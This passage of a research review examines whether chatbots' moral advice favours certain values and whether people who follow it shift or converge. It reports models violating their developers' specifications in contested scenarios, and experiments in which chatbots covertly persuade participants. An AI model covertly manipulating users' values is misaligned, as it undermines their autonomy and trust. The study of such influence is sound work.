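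More surprisingly, the average profile of the 47 people, which removes the differences between individuals, also correlated with the models at 0.99. In the illustrative model, this would put c near the population average, so the advice could make people more alike without any common shift. An auditor who looked only for a difference between the models and the average person would miss this effect.

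Correlation also ignores how strong a preference is. If people chose benevolence 3 percentage points more often than chance and models chose it 6 points more often, and the difference from chance doubled for every other value too, the correlation would still be 1. Huang and colleagues report that the models' scores were more extreme than people's. The models are therefore better described as resembling an exaggerated version of the average person.

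The wording of the options may account for some of the agreement. In one question, a separated parent objects that their three-year-old's father is taking the boy to a new partner's house without discussing it first. One option is to use their position as a parent to insist on being consulted about all future plans. Another is to meet the father and review their agreement. Almost any adviser would choose the meeting. If the options written to represent power usually sound unreasonable, advisers will reject them whatever their priorities are.

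Huang and colleagues also gave the models and the people a standard questionnaire about their values. The answers predicted their choices poorly, with a correlation of 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. Models rated benevolence among the most important values in the questionnaire, but Chen and colleagues found that connection was the value models most often gave up when they had to choose. The two studies used different dilemmas and labels, so their results don't clearly contradict each other, but the mismatch is still a good reason to distrust audits that rely only on models' stated values.

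### Agreement on the same case

Two models can have identical profiles and still often give opposite advice. Suppose ten people each face a conflict between career and partner. One model advises the first six to choose their career and the last four to choose their partner. The other advises the first four to choose their partner and the last six to choose their career. Both favour career 60% of the time, yet they agree about only two of the ten people. Huang and colleagues report correlations between profiles, but not how often two models chose the same option in the same dilemma, so their result can't rule this out.

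Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, showed that averaging can create this kind of false agreement. They gave five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing, such as physical harm and disloyalty, and asked which was morally worse. The descriptions covered seven moral principles at six levels of severity, and each pair appeared in both orders, which made twelve sets of choices per model. When they averaged each model's twelve sets, four of the five models produced almost the same ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking from any of the model's individual sets.

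An exact match across seven principles is a demanding standard, because swapping two nearly tied principles breaks it. Physical harm also came first or second in 28 of the 36 sets that produced a usable ranking, so the average had some basis in the individual rankings. But a shared average ranking is a weaker guide to what a particular user will hear than it seems.

The best case-by-case figures come from *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, gave yes-or-no verdicts on 100 scenarios, ranging from classic trolley problems to pandemic triage. Without extended reasoning, all five agreed on 79. Madur describes agreement on the other 21 as close to chance, but this is less striking than it sounds, because that group contains only scenarios on which the models disagreed.

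Five models form ten pairs, of which six agree in a 4–1 split and four agree in a 3–2 split. Madur reports an average of 5.4 agreeing pairs on the 21 disputed scenarios, so about 15 of those scenarios must have had only one model disagreeing with the rest. Across all 100 scenarios, two models agreed about 90% of the time. This suggests that the uniformity in VALACT-15K is probably not just a product of averaging. However, Madur wrote the scenarios, and only 70 are distinct because some are reworded or slightly altered versions of others. No people judged the scenarios, and two people might also agree on most of them.

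Models can also agree on a verdict for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found that most models closely matched the majority verdict of human annotators but differed from people in the moral grounds they chose. In Madur's test, Gemini 3 Flash labelled about 59% of its answers as utilitarian, meaning based on consequences, while GPT-5.5 appealed to duties more often than any other model. These labels are the models' own and may not describe how the models reached their verdicts, but users still read the reasons they are given. If one chatbot tells Carla to stay because she made a promise and another because she would be happier, they give the same advice but encourage different values.

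Models differ more when researchers test them on difficult trade-offs. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) generated over 300,000 scenarios that forced twelve models to put one value ahead of another, and found systematic differences between model families. Models also differ widely on ordinary Reddit quarrels if the comparison includes small models. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), GPT-4.1 blamed the person telling the story about 6% of the time, while two small models did so 47% and 49% of the time. Most people who ask a commercial chatbot for advice use the larger models, so the small models' different judgments probably add little variety to the advice people hear.

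### Dilemmas that divide people

Averages across all dilemmas also combine easy cases with contested ones. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) separated them in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, using 1,618 dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole, a forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the posts to make them harder for models to recognise. Each dilemma came with about 32 human verdicts on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers asked each model for the same number of verdicts, then compared how often people and the model judged the behaviour acceptable.

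When nearly all the commenters agreed, the models gave the same verdict. As the commenters became more divided, the models' verdicts differed more from theirs. On dilemmas that split people almost evenly, the proportion of each verdict from GPT models differed from the commenters' by about 34 percentage points. The models tended to converge on one verdict, usually that the behaviour was acceptable. Where half the commenters would have criticised a user, the chatbot might do so only one time in six.

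Such repetition is to be expected if a model resembles a single adviser, since one commenter asked thirty times would presumably repeat themselves too. Russo and colleagues tried to get more varied answers by having the models imitate people of different ages and genders, which did not help. They also took answers from a panel of ten models, but this only reduced the average gap to 22 points, compared with about 25 for the best single models. The panel result suggests that people who consult many chatbots still won't hear the range of verdicts they would get from a forum.

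The models' explanations of their verdicts also drew on a narrower range of value terms. The researchers used another language model to extract these terms, then grouped them into 60 categories.

| Share of all values mentioned | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Compassion | 6.6% | 4.5% |
| Ten most common values in each group | 81.6% | 35.2% |

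Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models, so the models mostly repeated popular values more often than people did. Some of the difference could be stylistic, since a model asked for a concise moral explanation is likely to write "autonomy" where a commenter writes "it's your wedding, do what you want". A broader measure of variety, calculated separately for each dilemma, shows a smaller difference. On a scale where 0 means every explanation mentions the same value and 1 means all values appear equally often, people averaged 0.57 and models 0.46.

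Russo and colleagues then tried to widen the range with a method they call Dynamic Moral Profiling. They first counted how often people mentioned each value, both overall and in dilemmas on a given topic. For each answer, they drew a few values at random from the distribution for that topic, so that values people mentioned often were drawn more often. They put these values and their weights in the prompt and asked the model to judge the dilemma accordingly. The average gap between models and people fell from 22 points to 8, and on the most divided dilemmas it fell from 31 to 5. The ten most common values fell from 81.6% of mentions to 51.3%.

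The method restores variety across many answers, but each user normally gets only one. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation assumes repeated questions. If a developer used this method, a random draw might give Ana an argument from loyalty and Ema one from freedom, regardless of which suited each of them better. This would be like asking a random stranger, which in the illustrative model removes a shared bias but prevents only a small part of the convergence.

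### Similar text and similar advice

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) makes perhaps the best-known claim that chatbots sound alike, and people often cite it in discussions of values. The researchers collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its content, then scored how similar the lists were. The average similarity between answers from the same model was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, while the averages for answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models from the Qwen family wrote exactly the same sentence.

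Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these scores need a better comparison. The original study compared them with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which are about 0.1 because the answers have no topic in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs behind the original scores exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but much of the reported similarity comes from answering the same question.

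The critique doesn't show that the answers are diverse. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80% of the answers mentioned a river. But people have compared time to a river for thousands of years, and nobody has measured how often they would do so if asked the same question. The researchers collected a few human answers but set them aside because they suspected chatbots had written most of them.

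Neither study provides much evidence about advice, because most of the requests were creative and a similarity score doesn't measure which side an answer takes. A reply telling Ana to accept the job and one telling her to refuse it could easily score above 0.7, since both would discuss her salary, the distance and her partner. Two replies with the same recommendation could score lower if one were a list and the other a story. The studies of value choices and verdicts are more useful for judging whether chatbots favour the same values.

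### Keeping things as they are

An adviser can favour whatever already exists rather than a particular value. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) describes a study in which researchers put more than 7,500 questions about cars, recipes, home heating and climate policy to 11 models. When the question was whether to proceed with a plan, the answer was yes 70% of the time if the plan was already in place and 34% of the time if it was new. These figures come from policy questions, where the effect was clearest, and may not hold for advice about a marriage or a career.

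This bias could preserve differences between people. If Ana has already settled in one city and Ema in another, advice to carry on keeps them in different cities. In the illustrative model, the bias acts like a higher s because the advice follows each user's starting point. But the Waterloo researchers also found that models tend to recommend what is common. Models recommended electric cars more often to people who said they lived in Norway, where most new cars are electric, than to people in Canada. In both countries, the models recommended electric cars at a lower rate than people were already buying them. Such advice could maintain the difference between Norwegians and Canadians while making people within each country more alike.

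Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found a related preference for doing nothing. In dilemmas that set a greater benefit against a moral rule, models endorsed inaction more often than a sample of Americans did. The same bias appeared in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. Most of the models also tended to answer "no", so their advice could reverse with the wording. For example, such a model may answer "no" both to a user who asks whether to take a job and to one who asks whether to turn it down.

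A preference for inaction seems to conflict with the finding by Chen and colleagues that models choose growth over security, because accepting a new job would usually count as both growth and change. However, the studies used different models and questions, and Chen and colleagues asked models to choose between two options rather than answer yes or no, which avoids a bias towards "no". It seems unwise to describe chatbots as generally adventurous or cautious on this evidence.

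### Wording, order and language

If small changes in wording alter a chatbot's advice, two people in the same position may get different advice for no good reason. This would make the advice less uniform, but not in a way anyone would want. It would also make an audit that uses only one wording of each question unreliable.

The answers are much more fragile in some tests than in others. When Chen and colleagues reversed the two options, about 92.5% of choices stayed the same. Madur gave five models ten pairs of scenarios that differed only in wording, and every model gave both scenarios the same verdict in at least nine pairs. The models' choices barely changed across the five versions of the instructions that Huang and colleagues used.

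By contrast, Wasson and colleagues found that reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking of principles, or the pattern of inconsistencies, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in the original order and second from last in the reverse order. The studies' results differ partly because a ranking of seven principles can change even if most of the individual choices don't. Wasson and colleagues also read the model's preference from the probabilities of its first token, before it could reason. Current chatbots often reason before answering, but in Madur's study turning reasoning on changed only 1% to 9% of verdicts.

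Model size also affects how stable a chatbot's moral judgements are. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* added text with no moral relevance to posts from r/AmITheAsshole. When the added text was negative, the rate at which the small model Qwen3-4B blamed the storyteller fell from 49% to 12%, while GPT-4.1's rate fell from 6.1% to 5.4%. Results from small models are therefore a poor guide to the stability of the chatbots most people use.

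There is less evidence on whether advice changes with the user's language. Huang and colleagues gave their ten models the values questionnaire in both English and Chinese, and the two profiles correlated at 0.95 or higher for every model. The questionnaire results therefore probably do not depend on testing in English. But the models answered the 15,000 advice questions only in English, and their questionnaire results only weakly predicted those choices, so a user who asks in Chinese about a family conflict might still get different advice.

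### Where a lean comes from

The most obvious possible cause is the training text, which Sourati and colleagues describe as tilted towards wealthy, Western and English-speaking people. Educated people probably write more of it as well. This could explain the emphasis on autonomy that Russo and colleagues found. Different companies also collect much of the same material. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models from different companies may resemble one another because they share training data or were trained on text that other models wrote, but they did not test either explanation.

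Training on human preferences could narrow the advice further. Developers often use human ratings to build a reward model, a separate system that scores the chatbot's answers during training. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each answer in a large set, and found that reward models tracked the average rating less well where people disagreed or where several answers were about equally good. If a reward model scores one of two equally good answers higher, training will push the chatbot towards that one. Varied human preferences could plausibly lead to uniform advice in this way, although the study didn't follow a chatbot through training. The evidence on training is more direct for the bias towards inaction. Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared models before and after the fine-tuning that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that the fine-tuning was the likely source of the bias.

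Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models not to steer users towards an agenda and to take an objective point of view by default. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to be even-handed on political questions and wary of promoting its own views, because a system that talks to so many people at once could have an outsized effect on society. It also mentions the homogenisation of views as something to avoid.

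Such rules are easier to apply to an election than to a job offer. Few people would call it political to spend most of a reply on Ema's career, and the developer may not notice a lean there. General principles can also conflict, because respecting a user's choice and caring about their long-term well-being may call for different advice. *Stress-Testing Model Specs* found that models violated their developers' specifications 5 to 13 times as often in scenarios where the models strongly disagreed with one another. Where the rules are unclear, the answer probably depends on what the model learned elsewhere. More detailed rules might fix the violations, but they could also make chatbots more alike if every developer adopted similar ones.

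Governments can also put pressure on developers. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs US agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order doesn't regulate what chatbots may tell private users, but a company that sells one model to everybody may find it cheaper to change the model for all of them. If several companies did this, a single buyer could shift the advice that many people receive. None of the audits covered here measured whether the order had this effect.

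### From the audit to the user

An audit usually gives a model a fully described dilemma, with no history, and records one answer. A real user might leave out half the facts, object to the first reply, and mention their religion in the fifth message. The chatbot may also remember earlier conversations or mirror the values the user expresses. The Waterloo result for Norway and Canada shows that a single detail can change the advice. An audit that omits such details measures what the chatbot would tell a stranger, but shows little about s, the degree to which it follows the user.

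Auditors also choose which dilemmas to test. VALACT-15K contains the same number of posts about investment and education as about relationships, and 54% of the posts in Chen and colleagues' sample came from r/AskWomenAdvice. Even a slight lean could affect millions of people if the question is very common, but few if hardly anyone asks it. Weighting ten models equally creates a similar problem, because a model with hundreds of millions of users matters more than one with a few thousand.

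These audits don't measure uptake, so their results would be the same whether the advice changed people's priorities a lot or very little. If every chatbot gives everyone the same advice, the uptake of 0.3 assumed earlier reduces the SD of people's priorities to 70% of its original value. An uptake of 0.03 reduces it only to 97%, a change that most studies would be too small to detect.

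## Experiments on whether people follow a chatbot's advice

A chatbot's lean towards certain values matters only if people act on its advice. The largest test of whether they do is *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In this trial, 2,302 adults in Britain talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their own lives. Two to three weeks later, about three quarters of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice. Other researchers have deliberately slanted a chatbot and measured how far people's judgements move. The trial is closer to real life, but these experiments provide better evidence about cause and effect.

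### A trial with real problems

Each participant chose health, careers or relationships, then answered 16 questions designed to identify one problem within that topic. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of nine versions of the chatbot. Eight gave advice about the problem and differed in whether the instructions stressed safety, whether the instructions called for concrete steps, and whether the model could see the participant's personal details. The ninth, the control, discussed the participant's hobbies. About 95% of participants returned for the follow-up, a very good rate for a study of this kind.

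In the eight advice groups, 75.6% of people said they had followed the chatbot's advice. So did 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies, where the chatbot also made recommendations even though its instructions didn't ask for any. Much of the 75.6% may therefore reflect a general readiness to follow suggestions, or to tell a researcher that one has.

People didn't seem to become more careful when more was at stake. A language model graded the main piece of advice in each conversation by how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse, and how long it would take. Participants reported following more than 60% of the advice with high or very high stakes, and Luettgau and colleagues found no reliable relation between the stakes and whether people followed the advice. Among people who discussed the most severe problems, 62% followed it. But most conversations were about fairly minor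 matters, and only a handful reached the top level of stakes. Three weeks is also too short to carry out some advice, such as moving to another city, so people who reported following it may sometimes have taken only a first step, such as looking at flats.

Of the three variations, only access to personal details reliably changed the rate, raising it from 73.6% to 77.7%. The trial can't show whether the chatbot made the same recommendation more convincing or recommended something closer to what the person already wanted. This difference matters for convergence in the illustrative model.

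### Following advice and being changed by it

The 75% figure is not an uptake of 0.75, because it can include people whose plans the advice didn't change. If Ema already intends to take the job and the chatbot tells her to take it, she still counts as following the advice. Luettgau and colleagues didn't record what people planned to do beforehand. The control group received advice about something else, so it didn't show what people with the same problems would have done without advice.

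Participants who found the advice more surprising were more likely to follow it, which suggests that people weren't only following advice they already agreed with. This is a correlation, and people who want a change in their lives may both welcome surprising advice and act on it. Younger people, religious believers and experienced chatbot users were also more likely to report following the advice. If uptake differs in the same way, a shared adviser would influence some groups more than others, which could make those groups less alike.

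Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge most of the other limits themselves. Participants reported their own behaviour, and may have misremembered it or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The trial covered one country and one model, a version of GPT-4o released in May 2024 that is now well behind current systems. It isn't obvious whether people would follow a newer model's advice more or less often. The researchers also did not score the advice for the values it favoured, so the trial can't show whether following it pushed people towards the same values.

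### Advice about a man on a bridge

Experiments on moral verdicts can test more directly whether advice changes people's judgments, because researchers can give similar people opposite advice. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) used a dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. Before giving a verdict, each participant read a short answer that recommended either pushing him or not. Only some of the answers included an argument. The researchers told some participants that the answer came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a "moral advisor".

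The table shows how many of the 1,269 participants judged it right to push.

| Source of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral adviser, with an argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral adviser, no argument | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

Because the researchers assigned the advice at random, the last column gives the minimum share of people whose verdict depended on it. Roughly half would have given the opposite verdict if they had read the opposite advice, which is a large effect for a few lines of text.

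Adding an argument to the advice made no detectable difference. Krügel and colleagues conclude that the influence comes from the dilemma rather than from a chatbot's skill at arguing, because both options are awful and any recommendation offers an easy way out. They also suspect that people justify the choice afterwards. Participants who followed the advice found it more plausible when it came from ChatGPT than when identical wording came from a moral adviser.

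The researchers created the human moral adviser's advice by removing the references to ChatGPT from ChatGPT's answers, so the experiment compares two labels on the same text. They found no statistically significant difference between the labels, but each group had only about 165 people. When the advice came with an argument, ChatGPT's influence was 14 points smaller than the moral adviser's, which by a rough calculation is about two standard errors. It is therefore fair to describe the two labels' influence as similar, but too strong to call it equal.

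The analysis also left out anyone who later failed to identify the adviser or the advice. People who skimmed the text are the least likely to have been influenced by it, so leaving them out probably makes the effect look larger. ChatGPT gave the answers in December 2022, soon after its release, and the researchers note that it has since stopped recommending either option in this dilemma.

Even such strong influence did not make everyone agree. ChatGPT's advice reversed the majority view, but about as many people disagreed with the majority after receiving its argument for pushing (30%) as after receiving its argument against (27%).

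### A chatbot that always argues back

Judgments made right after reading advice might not last, so Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked people again two weeks later. Fifty-three people recruited at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of 23, rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. One act was a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler because the student fell asleep in class. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again.

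For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the person's mind without saying so. For the other four, it chatted about harmless subjects such as cats and dogs. When trying to persuade, it argued for leniency if the person's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. It therefore disagreed with everybody but had no overall lean. In the job offer example, the same behaviour made the five invented people converge without a common shift.

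Low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on average, and high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1. Teng and colleagues report effect sizes (d, the difference measured in standard deviations) of 1.58 and 0.74. They also report larger effects two weeks later, from 1.04 to above 2, and describe the effect as lasting and even growing.

That description is too strong. The ratings after two weeks did not differ significantly from those straight after the conversation. The effect is also much smaller when the paper compares the persuasive conversations directly with the neutral ones, with a reported d of 0.18 at first and 0.41 later. Even these values are hard to reconcile with the published t-statistics, which imply a d nearer 0.5 at first and 0.3 later. That would mean the effect shrank.

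Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be less extreme the second time, could also explain some of the change. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, so natural drift and successful persuasion look the same. Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the neutral conversations into high and low first ratings, and the immediate effect remained. But after two weeks, high ratings had also fallen significantly in the neutral condition, where nobody had argued for leniency. The check for lasting effects compares the second rating with the third, so it doesn't show how much of the persuaded group's total change would have happened anyway.

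The neutral conversations never touched on the act, so they don't rule out another explanation. Thinking for five minutes about why a teacher might have lost his temper could soften a harsh judgement, no matter who the participant was talking to. A better control would have participants think or talk about the same act without a chatbot trying to sway them.

The researchers also asked how severely the person should be punished. The chatbot's influence on these answers was modest at first and undetectable overall two weeks later, possibly because the instructions targeted only judgements of immorality. Still, people can change their opinion of how wrong an act was without changing their opinion of what to do about it.

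The large effect sizes need discounting because only 26 people contributed to the analysis of both directions. Teng and colleagues chose their sample size on the assumption that the effect would be large. Small studies that find significant results tend to overestimate the effect, because a modest effect reaches significance in a small sample only when chance inflates it.

### Duty and consequences

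In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and better controlled study. They instructed one version of GPT-4o to reason from duties, such as never using a person merely as a means, and another to reason from consequences. Participants discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the two versions and gave their own verdict after each.

The scoring method separates concern for duty from concern for consequences, which an ordinary dilemma mixes together, so either score can rise without the other falling. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act produces a greater benefit, so duty counts against the act and consequences count in favour of it. In the other ten, the benefit is too small to justify the harm, so both count against it. The score for consequences, U, is the share of harms a person rejects in the second set minus the share they reject in the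 first. The score for duty, D, is the share rejected in the first set divided by 1 − U. Somebody who rejects nine of the ten harms in the second set and five of the ten in the first gets U = 0.4 and D = 0.83.

In the first experiment, 124 people took the test alone and then repeated it a week later with one of the chatbots. People who talked to the duty-based version scored higher on duty than the other group (d = 0.90), and people who talked to the consequence-based version scored higher on consequences (d = 0.98). When they took the test alone again after two weeks, the differences had shrunk but remained, at 0.53 and 0.73. These figures compare two groups pushed in different directions. The second experiment, with 274 Americans, included a group that never talked to a chatbot. Relative to that group, the effects were 0.77 for duty and 0.67 for consequences, somewhat smaller than the initial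 differences in the first experiment.

This result is more convincing than the one from Hong Kong. If talking about a dilemma for a few minutes had changed people's judgements by itself, both chatbots should have moved them the same way. Regression to the mean can't explain the difference either, because random assignment would spread it across both groups. The two-week test can't rule out memory effects, though, because participants saw the same 20 dilemmas each time and some may have recalled their earlier answers.

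Lyu and colleagues also tested whether the chatbots' influence extended to questions they had not discussed. After the dilemmas, participants in the second experiment rated 11 new policies that their local government might introduce, including looser abortion rules, compulsory vaccination, gun restrictions and the death penalty. The increase in duty scores went with lower support for ten of the 11 policies and less willingness to vote for any of them. The increase in scores for consequences had no detectable effect on support. The researchers argue that people who worry about doing wrong prefer to leave things as they are, whereas people who weigh consequences can still disagree about what the consequences will be.

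If that is right, a lean in moral reasoning could lead to a bias against change, whichever party proposes it. But this part of the evidence is weaker than the rest. The reported effects come from a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a chatbot's influence passes through the duty score. The researchers randomised the chatbot, not the duty score, and people who score high on duty may oppose new policies for some other reason. In addition, all 11 policies were presented as new, so the experiment can't separate dislike of change from dislike of these particular policies.

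### Writing with an opinionated assistant

In writing experiments, participants don't ask for advice. In the best-known early one, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant configured to argue one side. Separate judges found that the assistant affected the opinions in the posts, and the writers' own answers in a later survey also shifted.

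Mor Naaman, who worked on that study, and Sterling Williams-Ceci led a follow-up published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 participants in two experiments wrote short essays on topics such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. People who saw slanted suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale than those who did not. If the average person would otherwise have been at 3 and the assistant argued for 5, they moved about a quarter of the way towards its position, slightly less than the uptake of 0.3 assumed in the illustrative model. About three quarters of those who had the assistant's help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

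Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reported that suggestions shown during writing also moved opinions more than a prepared list of arguments did. The researchers explain this by saying that people persuade themselves when they write the slanted view in their own essays. That can't fully explain the shift, because Science News reported that it included people who hadn't accepted any suggestions. Perhaps a suggestion changes what writers think about next even when they reject it. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that inline suggestions are the most common way AI text enters people's writing, so many people are exposed to them without having asked for an opinion.

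These results concern opinions on public issues, which can change while a person's values stay the same. The same kind of assistant could presumably keep suggesting sentences about Ana's ambitions as she writes to her employer, but these studies did not measure whether that would change how much she values her career.

### Whether warnings help

Two experiments suggest that disclosing a chatbot's lean is not an easy remedy, because people are still influenced when they know about it. In the successor study, warnings didn't prevent the shift, whether participants saw them before or after writing. In the earlier *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), participants who talked to a partisan model shifted their opinions and their allocation of a budget towards its side, and recognising the bias did not reduce its effect.

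Two newer studies are more encouraging because warnings reduced the AI's influence. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that, among 2,144 participants, chatbots were less successful at correcting misconceptions after people heard that the model was biased against their own party. A strong warning reduced persuasion by 28% and a milder one by 23%. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) found that people making medical decisions followed fewer wrong suggestions when the researchers stressed how often the AI made mistakes rather than how often it was right.

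The successful warnings may have worked because they gave people a specific reason for distrust, such as a hostile party or a known error rate, while a statement that the assistant may be biased is much less specific. This is a guess, since the studies also differ in their tasks. Even the strong political warning left about 70% of the persuasive effect intact. It also worked by making people suspicious of the other side, which could deepen divisions if people discount only the advice they dislike. None of these studies tested a warning about values, such as telling users that a chatbot's advice tends to put careers ahead of relationships.

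### Invented problems and obvious aims

Most of these participants had nothing at stake, and few people have thought about the dilemma of the man on the bridge enough to hold a firm view. Such judgements are probably easier to change than a decision about one's own partner. But a person with a real problem may be more anxious for someone to settle it, which is close to what Krügel and colleagues think happened in their experiment. The effect may therefore be no smaller for real decisions in general, although a smaller effect seems likely for decisions that people have already thought hard about.

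Participants may also guess what the researchers are looking for. Someone who rates an act, hears five minutes of argument and then rates it again can easily work out which answer would count as a success. Teng and colleagues don't report asking participants directly whether they noticed the manipulation. They infer that participants didn't, because they found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing. But participants could find the two equally convincing and still realise that the persuasive one was meant to change their minds.

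Better designs can reduce both problems. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) hid their question about feminism among others on social media and climate change. Their control group recorded their own views on feminism aloud, which helps separate the chatbot's influence from the effect of thinking about the subject. The researchers instructed some chatbots to take a side but did not instruct them to persuade. These chatbots still moved opinions in both directions across a sample of 616, and the feminist version moved them further.

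### What a deliberate push can't show

In nearly all of these experiments, apart from the trial in Britain, the researchers tell the model which side to take, and it keeps to that side for the whole conversation. A commercial chatbot's lean is usually less consistent. It might mention the career first, or give the partner's wishes one paragraph instead of two, and then agree with whatever the user says next. A result such as d = 0.7 shows how much a company or government could move people's moral judgements if it wanted to, but it is a poor estimate of the effect ordinary chatbots already have.

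In one experiment, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared models told to argue one side of a policy with the same models given no such instructions. The instructed models moved voters by more than 10 percentage points relative to the uninstructed ones, which had no detectable effect. However, Frantzi and colleagues did find a shift with a model given no stance.

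An experiment on a default lean needs a chatbot with its ordinary instructions and a comparison group that thinks about the same problem without a chatbot. Alternatively, it could compare two commercial models that audits have shown to lean differently, or give half the participants a version with the lean removed. All of these designs need many more people. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a study needs about 33 people in each of two groups if the effect size (d) is 0.7. If the default lean's effect is a quarter of that size, the study needs more than 500 people in each group.

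## Experiments on whether people become more alike after talking to a chatbot

To find out whether a chatbot makes people more alike, researchers have to measure how much people differ before and after a conversation, then compare the change with that in a group that had no such conversation. Few have done this. The two most useful experiments, both from 2026, used commercial chatbots with no instructions to persuade. In both, average views moved in much the same way whichever model people talked to, but people did not clearly converge on a ranking of values or a view of policy. In several writing experiments, by contrast, people's texts did become more alike.

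### Three dilemmas and a thinking partner

Rahman and colleagues measured values directly. Their 200 American participants each completed three rounds in about half an hour. In each round, they read a request for advice, wrote a reply of at least 30 words, and filled in part of a questionnaire about their own values. One request concerned the job offer in another city. Another came from an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship whose stepfather wanted him to study law for the family's reputation. The third came from a 23-year-old who paid half his family's rent and did most of the caring for a sibling with a learning disability, but had just signed a lease two hours away.

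Nobody used AI in the first or third round. In the second, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (50 each) until they had sent five messages or ten minutes had passed. The chatbots were told not to recommend anything. Every conversation opened with the same prewritten question about what to weigh, so that a participant's first message couldn't reveal a preference for the model to agree with. The other 50 participants, the control group, read a fixed AI-written text of about 350 words that restated considerations already in the dilemma. The order of the dilemmas varied, and each round used different questions about values, so participants couldn't repeat their earlier answers.

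The questionnaire describes people with various aims and asks how similar each one is to the participant, from 1 to 6. After subtracting each participant's average rating, the researchers calculated:

personal focus = (4O + 3E)/7 − (C + T)/2

Here O, E, C and T are the scores for openness to change, self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence. The weights 4 and 3 reflect the number of questions about openness to change and self-enhancement, respectively. A score of zero means a person gives equal weight to personal and social values.

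### A common shift that faded

All four groups started slightly on the social side, and the three chatbot groups crossed to the personal side after the conversations. Compared with the control group, personal focus rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini (d = 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37). These effects are close to the 0.4 SD shift that turned an even split into 66-34 in the earlier arithmetic. The three models' effects did not differ detectably, though the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.37 points or more between two models.

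Almost all of the shift came from self-enhancement, which the researchers measured with just three questions in each round. Participants' raw ratings of self-transcendence changed little. Their adjusted self-transcendence scores fell mainly because they rated everything somewhat higher after the chat, and the adjustment subtracts that general rise. So participants reported caring more about getting ahead, but not much less about other people.

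This fits the audit by Chen and colleagues only loosely. The models' low scores for connection match the participants' move away from social values. But the models also favoured growth, which is closer to openness, and openness accounted for little of the participants' shift.

One task later, the chatbot groups differed from the control group by between −0.06 and +0.08, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The gap closed partly because personal focus rose by 0.11 points in the control group between the second and third rounds, while it fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points in the chatbot groups. The average profiles of the chatbot groups were still nearly 60% as far from their starting points as they had been straight after the chat. The chatbots' extra effect had disappeared, but giving advice on three such dilemmas in a row may move people towards personal values even without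 a chatbot.

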